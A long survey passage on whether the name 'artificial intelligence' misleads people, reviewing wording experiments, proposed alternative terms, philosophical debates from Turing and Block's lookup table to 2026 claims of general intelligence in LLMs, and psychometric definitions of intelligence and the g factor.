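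In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) began by testing the terms without describing any system. Each of 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". They used five-point scales to rate how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, human-like and competent they thought the thing it named was.

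| Property | Share of the variation in ratings that the term explained |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Human-likeness | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. They also rated it as more competent than "algorithm", "machine learning", "automated system" or "decision support system", though "computer" and "computer program" also scored fairly high.

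These effects are large, but many of the differences are not mistakes. A robot is easier to picture than an algorithm, and most people have used a computer program more often than a sophisticated statistical model. The ratings for human-likeness come closer to showing false beliefs, since one item was about whether the thing "has intentions". But participants were judging a whole category, which for some may have included robots from films.

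The same people then compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and evaluating job interviews. No other term produced a significantly different result from "artificial intelligence". The largest gap between terms was 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale, while ratings for diagnosing mental illness were 1.73 points lower than ratings for identifying faces. People thus had firm ideas about what machines do well, and the name hardly changed them. Langer and colleagues caution that the comparison with a human may have hidden an effect of the name by making participants think of every term as "not a human".

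In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned an employee a maintenance job or rated his work from recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers used six terms for the system and added a human manager for comparison, which left about 44 people for each combination of term and task. Participants rated fairness and trust on seven-point scales.

Participants trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". They also considered it less fair than the algorithm or the statistical model, though a longer questionnaire on procedural justice showed no effect of wording. If the word "intelligence" made people trust machines too much, participants should have trusted "artificial intelligence" more. The effect of wording also depended on the task. Of the six terms tested, "sophisticated statistical model"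 got the best ratings for evaluating a person's work and the worst for assigning it.

Bender and Inie have tested the claim about trust themselves. With two co-authors they published *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 954 people. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two shopping assistants or two health apps, and wrote two short advertisements for each product. One used human-like language and the other avoided it. The human-like language was of four kinds:

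- words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide"
- words for acting independently, such as "choose" or "monitor"
- biological metaphors, such as "neurons"
- words for communicating, such as "ask" or "tell"

Every participant read about pairs of products, with one product in each pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language, and chose which to trust. Participants chose the product described in human-like language 51.0% of the time when they thought of themselves as users, and 50.9% of the time when they judged which product would give its users better output. Neither result differs significantly from the 50% expected if the wording had no effect. Education and knowledge of computers made no significant difference.

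Words for thinking had a small advantage when the researchers combined the results of two rounds. Almost all of it came from the first round, in which these words described recommendation systems and personal assistants and received about 55% of the choices. In the second round, the words described tutoring and shopping products, and their share fell to about 50%. The products may therefore explain the advantage.

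This experiment is a fair test of whether human-like wording sells a product, but a poor test of whether people understand the product. Participants had to pick one product even if they trusted neither, and several wrote that they had chosen the lesser of two evils. Others explained their choice by guessing how the product worked. One person who had read the neutral description of a skin-checking app still formed the unsupported belief that it would make fewer mistakes because it compared photographs.

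Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a version with human-like language, and the other half got a neutral version. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers kept 815 people after excluding those who failed a reading test.

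Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes in their answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

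When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on one. For LLMs alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers). Readers of the human-like texts about LLMs also did not adopt such language in their own writing.

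The frightening articles did change some opinions. Readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing. A single reading session can therefore change people's minds, so stubborn participants alone do not explain the lack of an effect in the main experiment. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over years of reading, which their experiment could not detect.

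Other results are mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Dorsch and Deroy, which found that calling AI in cars "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had no overall effect on how people judged it. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided the blame for harm between the system and its creators. That supports one of the critics' main worries, that words like "decided" draw attention away from the company responsible. Hou and colleagues also measured responsibility and found no such effect, but they spread human-like wording through long articles instead of presenting the system as either an agent or an instrument.

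### Attitudes and false beliefs

Almost everything these researchers measured is an attitude, a preference or a forecast. The experiments can't show whether people's trust was too high or too low, because the products were fictional or the descriptions too brief to judge. Forecasts about whether AI will match human teachers in 20 years can't be checked yet. None of the three main experiments tested false belief directly, by having people predict what a particular system would get right and wrong and then comparing their predictions with what it did.

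They also provide limited evidence about the word "intelligence". In the example that Hou and colleagues give, both versions contain "AI boom" and "deep learning". Inie and colleagues gave some products names with "AI" in them, such as "DermAI Scan". These two experiments therefore tested the verbs around the word, not the word itself. Only Langer and colleagues replaced "artificial intelligence" with other terms, and they did so before ChatGPT made LLMs familiar to the public.

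People who define intelligence differently also disagree about which beliefs are false. Bender and Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, so for them a reader who believes that an LLM is intelligent is mistaken, though by McCarthy's standard the same belief may be true. Experimenters can avoid this dispute by asking only questions with agreed answers, such as whether a chatbot gives the same reply every time or whether a person checked the reply.

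Beliefs about a system's intelligence do seem to matter for whether people take its advice. In a preregistered study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, which Freire and colleagues describe, participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with emotions were slightly less likely to. The study shows a correlation and did not vary the wording used to describe ChatGPT. If a word did make people think a system was more competent, they might rely on it more, but the experiments provide little sign that a change of wording is enough to do that.

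The evidence so far suggests that the name "artificial intelligence" brings to mind something more human-like than "algorithm" does, and that it can make a decision seem less fair or trustworthy. Nobody has shown that the name causes lasting false beliefs about what a real system can do, but the question hasn't been properly tested.

### Proposals for other names

Some critics want to drop the word without waiting for better evidence. Inie and colleagues recount that in 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, announced plans to stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", partly because the public might think the technology more capable than it is. Francis Hunger made a similar case in *Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'!* (2023). But any replacement will have its own connotations, and a name that makes people underestimate a system can also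 do harm.

**Automation.** Inie and colleagues prefer "probabilistic automation", because they find discussions clearer when people talk about automating particular tasks. The phrase raises useful questions, such as which task a company has automated and who used to do it. "Probabilistic" also makes it clear that the output may be wrong or vary. But "automation" suggests a machine that repeats a procedure someone designed in advance. In late 2026 an LLM agent can work on a large software project for hours, choosing each step based on the results of the last, and LLMs have proved theorems that were new to mathematicians. A manager who thought of such an agent as an automated production line would underestimate both what it could achieve and how far it could stray from its instructions.

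In June 2026 Bender and Inie followed their article with a guide to wording in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They suggest, for example, calling an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". Unlike "assistant", this term makes it clear that the agent changes things. "Unverified" is a good default for text nobody has checked, but it is wrong when a program has passed its tests or a proof checker has accepted a proof.

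Quintarelli's acronym SALAMI works much like G0034. Anyone who asks whether SALAMI will fall in love is likely to notice how much the question depended on the name "artificial intelligence". SALAMI would be less useful as an everyday label, because a joke name doesn't describe what a system can do and may suggest that the system is trivial. Its full form also includes "learning" and "inferences", words that critics want to remove.

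In a 2023 essay in The New Yorker, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that LLMs are better thought of as a form of social collaboration, in which a program combines the work of many people. This reminds users that the model depends on what others wrote, and it raises the question of whether those people deserve credit or payment. But "collaboration" normally implies that the participants agreed to take part, and most of the writers did not know that a company was using their work. The term also suggests that everything in the output came from some contributor. That fits the first stage of training better than it fits reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for successful attempts that no person wrote.

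Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) describe large models as cultural and social technologies, comparing them with older inventions for handling what people know. In Freire and colleagues' summary, the models give access to human knowledge as libraries do, and reorganise it on a large scale as markets and bureaucracies do. The philosopher Harvey Lederman objects that a library only passes on what is in it, while an LLM can transform information and produce new combinations. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is less open to this objection, because they produce results that no individual planned.

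This proposal is the most informative about LLMs as institutions, and it directs attention to who controls them. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account, since people do not usually think of a cultural technology as carrying out transactions. It also leaves out chess programs and other systems that do not draw on a large body of human writing. It is not really a rival to "intelligence", because a system could be a social technology and still be good at solving problems.

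Rehak thinks replacing AI's whole vocabulary is unrealistic, since many of the terms are established in science, but wants scientists and journalists to choose words close to the technical facts when they speak to outsiders. Bender and Inie recommend describing systems by what people use them for. Mills and Angell have proposed a substitute for "hallucination", the usual term for an LLM's false statements, because the word implies that the system perceives things.

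| Usual wording | Suggested wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| intelligent | automated | Rehak |
| learning | changing or improving the configuration | Rehak |
| decision | calculation | Rehak |
| recognition | detection | Rehak |
| good at | good for | Bender and Inie |
| the system knows the answer | the system's output contains the answer | Freire and colleagues |
| hallucination | AI mirage | Mills and Angell |

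Some of these are improvements. "The output contains the answer" describes only what a user can observe. "Good for" makes people ask what the system is for and who benefits. Even a modest word like "tools" can attract objections. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" because companies sell these systems for profit.

Other substitutions remove useful distinctions. "Calculation" covers everything a computer does, so it does not distinguish a spreadsheet from an agent that chooses between two ways of repairing a program. Rehak would drop "autonomy" and "agency" entirely as completely misleading. But people who supervise an agent need a word for how much it does without asking them, and the OECD and the EU use "autonomy" in roughly this sense. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some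 independence while people set its goals and limits. They would keep mental words as shorthand, provided the speaker makes clear which ability they mean and does not imply a human-like mind.

The safest way to describe a system that does one job is to say what it does, without using a general noun. A doctor learns far more from "This program marks areas of an X-ray that may show a tumour, and it misses one tumour in ten" than from "AI" or "automation". This works less well for an LLM, because nobody can list all the tasks that people will give it. Describing how well it will handle unlisted tasks requires a word for general ability, and so far none of the proposed replacements for "intelligence" provides one.

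## Does a system have to work in a certain way inside to be intelligent?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether intelligence depends only on what a system can do or also on how the system does it. Whether it is false, and not just misleading, to call current AI systems "intelligent" depends partly on which view is right.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He rejected defining "think" by ordinary usage because the answer would then depend on an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, and the man tries to pass for the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. In the usual modern version, called the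 Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person.

Turing thought that a machine that passed his imitation game should count as thinking, but that a thinking machine might still fail because it thought so differently from a person. He trusted conversation because people have no better evidence about one another. They can't observe each other's thoughts, so they follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Oral examiners also rely on conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote.

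Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. LLMs have passed that mark. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a March 2025 test there, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real people. Turing also expected that by the year 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, but people still dispute that machines think.

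### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that sensible conversation is never enough to make a system intelligent. Judges are easy to fool, as ELIZA had shown, so he replaced their verdict with a stricter standard, the capacity to give a sensible reply to anything anyone might type. He then described a machine that would meet this standard without being intelligent.

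A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's lines all make sense. The team might, for example, choose replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The argument has five steps:

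1. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones is possible in principle.
2. A machine that searched the list would reply sensibly to anything.
3. This machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because every clever reply is one that a programmer thought of.
4. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.
5. An intelligent being could have exactly the same capacity, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

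Block calls this conclusion psychologism. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, and not being cleverer than someone else.

Block's argument rules out looking up responses in a table as a form of intelligence, but it leaves open many other ways of producing behaviour. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also thinks that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine rather than to them. He says the table lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles, but he admits that he cannot say much more. His argument therefore doesn't provide a test for whether other systems are intelligent.

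Most people who hear the argument accept its third step, but McDermott, who coined "wishful mnemonic", does not. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules could then convert the program into a table that gives the same replies, without any programmer thinking them up. He argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them, since the table is only an optimised version of the program. This works against the remark about the programmers, but it is less effective against Block's main reason, that the machine only searches and copies. Block says the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident.

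### Could an LLM be such a table?

A table of this kind would be enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single imaginable counterexample refutes such a claim.

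The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a physically possible table could last. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which makes about 17 bits a second. Every extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the machine needs at least one bit for each conversation, the longest test it can pass is

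t = log₂(αr³) / β

where r is the machine's radius, α sets how many bits fit into a given volume, and β is the 17 bits a second. Shieber let the machine fill the universe and store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. It would last 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 of a second. Signals also need time to cross the machine, and allowing for that reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than six.

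Shieber (2006) suggested a small change, which is to count a pass on the test as strong statistical evidence rather than logical proof. The table is then no longer a problem, because no such table can exist.

An LLM is too small to be Block's machine, which stores all its replies in advance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) puts the largest version of Llama 2 at 70 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 1.1 trillion bits, roughly what fits on a memory card. The model can discuss an astronomical number of topics in any order. It couldn't store replies for that many conversations, so it must compose most of them as it goes.

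But an LLM could still be unintelligent despite being smaller than the table. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point in a comment below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He writes that the table was only meant to show that an unintelligent system can produce good output, which leaves open how big such a system must be. He thinks LLMs are unintelligent and show that it can be fairly small. But whether LLMs are unintelligent is the question in dispute, and the table gives no reason to think that a system that works differently is unintelligent too. Block did foresee a smaller machine, with a modest number of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's.

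Memorisation explains some of what LLMs do. Millière and Buckner note that deep networks can learn the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no rule to discover, and that LLMs sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. They propose treating "it only retrieves stored answers" as the default hypothesis and testing it against the evidence, which they think refutes it.

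### A network that stopped memorising

One way to test that hypothesis is to give a system questions whose answers it cannot have stored. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so lacks the answer to 13 × 12. Another way is interpretability, the study of the network's internal activity.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a network on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network memorised the examples, but this did not help it with other sums. As training continued, it developed a general procedure for calculating the answer. It then lost the parts that stored the memorised answers.

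The training task was the same throughout, so someone who knew only the task could not have told which method the network was using. The experiment also shows that training on examples can produce something quite unlike a lookup table. It does not show how often this happens in an LLM, which learns from untidy text and may calculate some answers and recall others. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to "induction heads" in language models. These are parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict what comes next, so they can continue a pattern that is new to the model.

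A general procedure isn't enough for intelligence either, since a pocket calculator has one for addition. Someone who accepts Block's argument and wants to call an LLM intelligent still has to say how varied and flexible its procedures must be, and Block's "richness" doesn't give a way to measure that.

### Acting without thinking

The philosopher Luciano Floridi concludes that AI is "agency without intelligence". On this view, engineers have built systems that can succeed at a task without the intelligence a person would need for it. A dishwasher cleans plates without washing them as a person does, and an LLM can write a competent letter without understanding it. This would explain why a system can do a task well but fail at something easy for any person who can do that task.

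The problem with Floridi's description is that it fits every possible success. If a machine proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, he can say it did so without intelligence, but then intelligence must be something other than the ability to solve hard problems. He would need to explain what it is and how to detect it.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, makes a more limited point about words such as "knows" and "believes". If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", an LLM supplies "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that, strictly speaking, this answers the question of which words are likely to come next in text of that kind, not the question of who first walked on the Moon. A person who believes something can check it against the world and change their mind, which a model on its own cannot do. He accepts the words as convenient shorthand and says they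 may fit better when the model is part of a larger system with access to the world. That exception now matters because LLM agents receive the results of their actions and adjust to them, so they have at least some of what Shanahan found missing in a model on its own.

### The case that LLMs have general intelligence

In February 2026, two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued in the journal Nature that current LLMs are already generally intelligent. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, they require both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those fields). They do not require perfection,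 mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or abilities beyond any human's. They set no exact threshold, but think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. People do not look inside one another's heads to check for understanding. They infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues see no reason to treat machines differently. They sort the evidence into three levels:

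- the level of the Turing test, with basic literacy and adequate conversation
- the expert level, with gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields
- the superhuman level, with revolutionary discoveries

They place the best LLMs at the expert level and point out that few people reach the superhuman level. Daily Nous quotes their answers to several objections.

| Objection to calling LLMs intelligent | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
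|---|---|
| They have no body. | The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and was no less intelligent for it. |
| They do not set their own goals. | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. |
| They have no model of the world. | Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. |
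| They state falsehoods with confidence. | So do people, who have false memories and biases. |
| They need far more examples than a child. | A chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one. |

The answer about falsehoods is sound for a single mistake, since nobody thinks that one confident mistake makes a person unintelligent. The answer about bodies is weaker. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismisses one human ability, controlling a body, as an anthropocentric demand. Another commenter, Will Conner, adds that the usual reason for requiring a body is that a system needs feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking had plenty of. The answer about models of the world does not address Block's argument. His table would also correctly answer questions about what would happen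 if things were different, so by this standard it would have a model of the world.

Maudlin objects to the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The best explanation of behaviour has to take account of everything one knows, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would prove little if the shopper knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Likewise, a good essay is strong evidence of intelligence in an unaided person, but weaker evidence in a machine trained to reproduce what intelligent people write.

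This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence no matter how much there is. Imitation plausibly explains an ordinary essay, but it is a much less plausible explanation of a correct solution that nobody had written before. So it matters how many of the systems' successes are new solutions like this.

### Are people and LLMs comparable black boxes?

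In a later letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and LLMs. Vannacci says that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes that can be judged only by their output. Vannacci argues that the concept of intelligence comes from people, whose behaviour nobody can explain in another way, whereas engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

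The first difficulty with this is that "it predicts the next token" describes a task and, as *Representation in large language models* observes, leaves open which procedure the model uses to carry it out. The network that learned modular addition used two procedures for one task, and only one resembled a lookup table. Engineers know how they trained an LLM, but they do not yet know most of what it learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, says in Johnson's report that "we do not understand why we were successful".

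Vannacci's condition also seems impossible to meet, because every physical system does what its mechanism makes it do. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells. An explanation of how something works can show that it is unintelligent, as with the table, but only because of the particular mechanism it describes.

### Benchmarks and generality

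A second reply in Nature came from the Italian researchers Quattrociocchi and Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about LLMs. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on benchmarks is not generality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks are narrow, and developers can train a system for them. The paper cites research in which medical models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. The models had evidently reached the right answers without relying on the medical evidence.

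They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but that does not mean they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, LLMs and people often agreed on how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

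Both examples support a weaker conclusion than Block's. Researchers found the difference between the models and the people by looking at more of their behaviour, specifically how confident they were in hard cases. The remedy is to test a system more widely, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Block's machine, however, could not be exposed by any test of its replies.

Some of the reply is already out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that LLMs struggled with long tasks and solved open mathematical problems mostly by recombining existing techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. LLM agents now handle long software projects, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The general point about benchmarks still holds, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher benchmark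 scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is already intelligent often complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Turing had met a similar reaction by 1950. People told him a machine would never have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new, and if he described a method by which a machine could do one of these things, they thought the method "rather base". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a general version of the complaint to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In his view, people want to keep humans special, so they dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. Chess, for example, lost its standing as a sign of thought after Deep Blue beat the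 world champion in 1997.

Yet people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about what counts as evidence. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. An observer who learns this and stops regarding Jones as a genius hasn't changed the meaning of the word, because the ordinary idea of intelligence already allowed for misleading performances.

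Chess is a similar case. Skill at chess is a sign of wider ability in people, but Deep Blue could only play chess. It was reasonable to stop treating skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, but not to say that people had never needed intelligence to play it.

A revision is suspect if the only reason for it is that someone now understands the system's method, because understanding how brains work would then count against them too. It is also suspect if most people would fail the new standard. Scientific American jokes that machines now have to write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. And a new condition that only excludes the latest awkward case explains nothing. Block criticised defenders of the behavioural standard for this when they wanted to add that an intelligent system must avoid explosive growth in the amount of searching it does. That condition would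 exclude his table, but the next counterexample would require another one. Critics who add a requirement each time a machine succeeds have the same problem.

The date of an objection to the Turing test helps show whether it is principled or merely convenient. According to McDermott, McCarthy had mentioned a table-lookup machine in 1956. McCarthy and Shannon held at the time that a definition of thinking must consider how a machine arrives at its responses, which was a stricter standard than the one McCarthy gave in 2007. Their objection and Block's are both decades older than GPT-4.5's pass, so people who dismiss the result for either reason have less to explain than people who accepted the test until a machine passed it.

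Those who say that AGI has arrived face the opposite accusation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening the term, and Story's comment about bodies is a similar complaint. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* suggests why neither side can hold the other to a fixed standard. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. To agree on a standard before the next result comes in, the two sides would have to say which abilities count and how they are related.

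## What do psychologists and cognitive scientists mean by intelligence?

Psychologists largely agree on what intelligence tests show but agree much less on what "intelligence" means, and some of the best-known researchers wanted to stop using the word.

### Fifty-two signatures and two dozen definitions

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994) defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It describes this capability as broader than book learning or skill at taking tests. Linda Gottfredson, who studied intelligence at the University of Delaware, drafted the statement during a bitter public argument over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and social class in the United States. She thought many critics were misrepresenting the research,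 so she listed 25 points that she considered mainstream. The Wall Street Journal published them with the signatures of 52 professors.

Gottfredson invited 131 experts to sign the statement, and 100 replied by the deadline. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream and eleven did not know whether it did. Only four people disputed the concept of general intelligence. But the experts could not change the wording, so a signature shows only that a researcher could accept the definition along with 24 other points. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* describes agreement on the definition as widespread but not unanimous.

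Experts agree less when they write their own definitions. In 1921 a journal asked 14 leading American psychologists to define intelligence. Lewis Terman defined it as the power to think abstractly, and Edward Thorndike as the power to give good responses from the standpoint of truth or fact. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts and got two dozen different definitions. In *Intelligence* (1995), a report for the American Psychological Association, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues concluded that no concept of intelligence "commands universal assent".

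Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who spent decades studying differences in mental ability, thought a shared definition of intelligence was a "hopeless quest". In *The g Factor* (1998), he recommended that psychologists discard the term, as chemists discarded "phlogiston", the substance they once believed escaped from burning things. In 1927, the British psychologist Charles Spearman had already called "intelligence" "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none".

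Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, give a more hopeful account of the same two surveys. The experts of 1921 emphasised the ability to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings. Those of 1986 did too, and added the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Both accounts are fair, because the experts largely agree on the central examples of intelligence but disagree about what else counts.

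Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, criticise the definition with 52 signatures for being little more than a list of such examples. A list is good enough for recognising intelligence in someone who can do everything on it, but it is much less useful for judging a machine that can do only some of those things, because it doesn't weight the abilities or set a minimum.

The consensus also comes mostly from Western academics. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly with other people. Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperation and social responsibility as part of intelligence. These differences suggest that people apply the word to the abilities they value, so experiments alone can't determine what it should include.

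### Starting from the tests

The American psychologist Edwin Boring tried to avoid the dispute by starting from measurement. His *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) defines measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He meant this as a starting point for psychologists to extend as they learned more. He also wished they had chosen a more technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

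Sternberg and Kaufman call this definition "empty and circular". It would be if anything labelled an intelligence test counted as one, but Boring required a new measure to correlate with the established tests. He would not accept an animal's skill in a maze as intelligence until someone had shown such a correlation. This rule cannot justify the first tests, however, which their makers had to choose on other grounds. Alfred Binet, for example, designed his 1905 test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help.

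Most psychologists now treat intelligence as a construct, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. Anxiety and self-esteem are also constructs, and Gignac and Szodorai compare such constructs with energy in physics. A test can therefore fail to measure intelligence, which Boring's definition, taken literally, does not allow. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

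Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent scores, but a reliable test can still partly measure the wrong thing. If job applicants take a reasoning test in a language they barely speak, their scores may be much the same each time but will partly reflect vocabulary. Jensen puts the reliability of typical IQ tests at 0.90 to 0.95, where 1 would mean no measurement error, but this figure does not show what the tests measure. To find that out, researchers check whether the scores behave as their theory predicts. For instance, scores on a reasoning test should be more closely related to scores on other reasoning tests than to scores on spelling tests.

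The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people know how to isolate length, whether in a row of soldiers or a heap of bricks, but that an intelligence test is not that kind of measure. This difference matters more for machines than it did for army recruits, because IQ tests were designed for people.

### One dimension from many tests

In 1904 Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Jensen wrote that psychologists had tried for a century to find mental tests that were truly unrelated, and that every attempt had failed.

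The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises these correlations. Researchers estimate it with factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis, which is easier to follow in a small example.

Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of how widely scores are spread), which makes a total of 3. The method then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The three tests are interchangeable here, so they get equal weights of 1/√3. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue:

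λ₁ = [1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)] / 3 = 2

The first component therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67%. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each. If the tests had been unrelated, all three eigenvalues would have been 1, and each component would have accounted for 33%.

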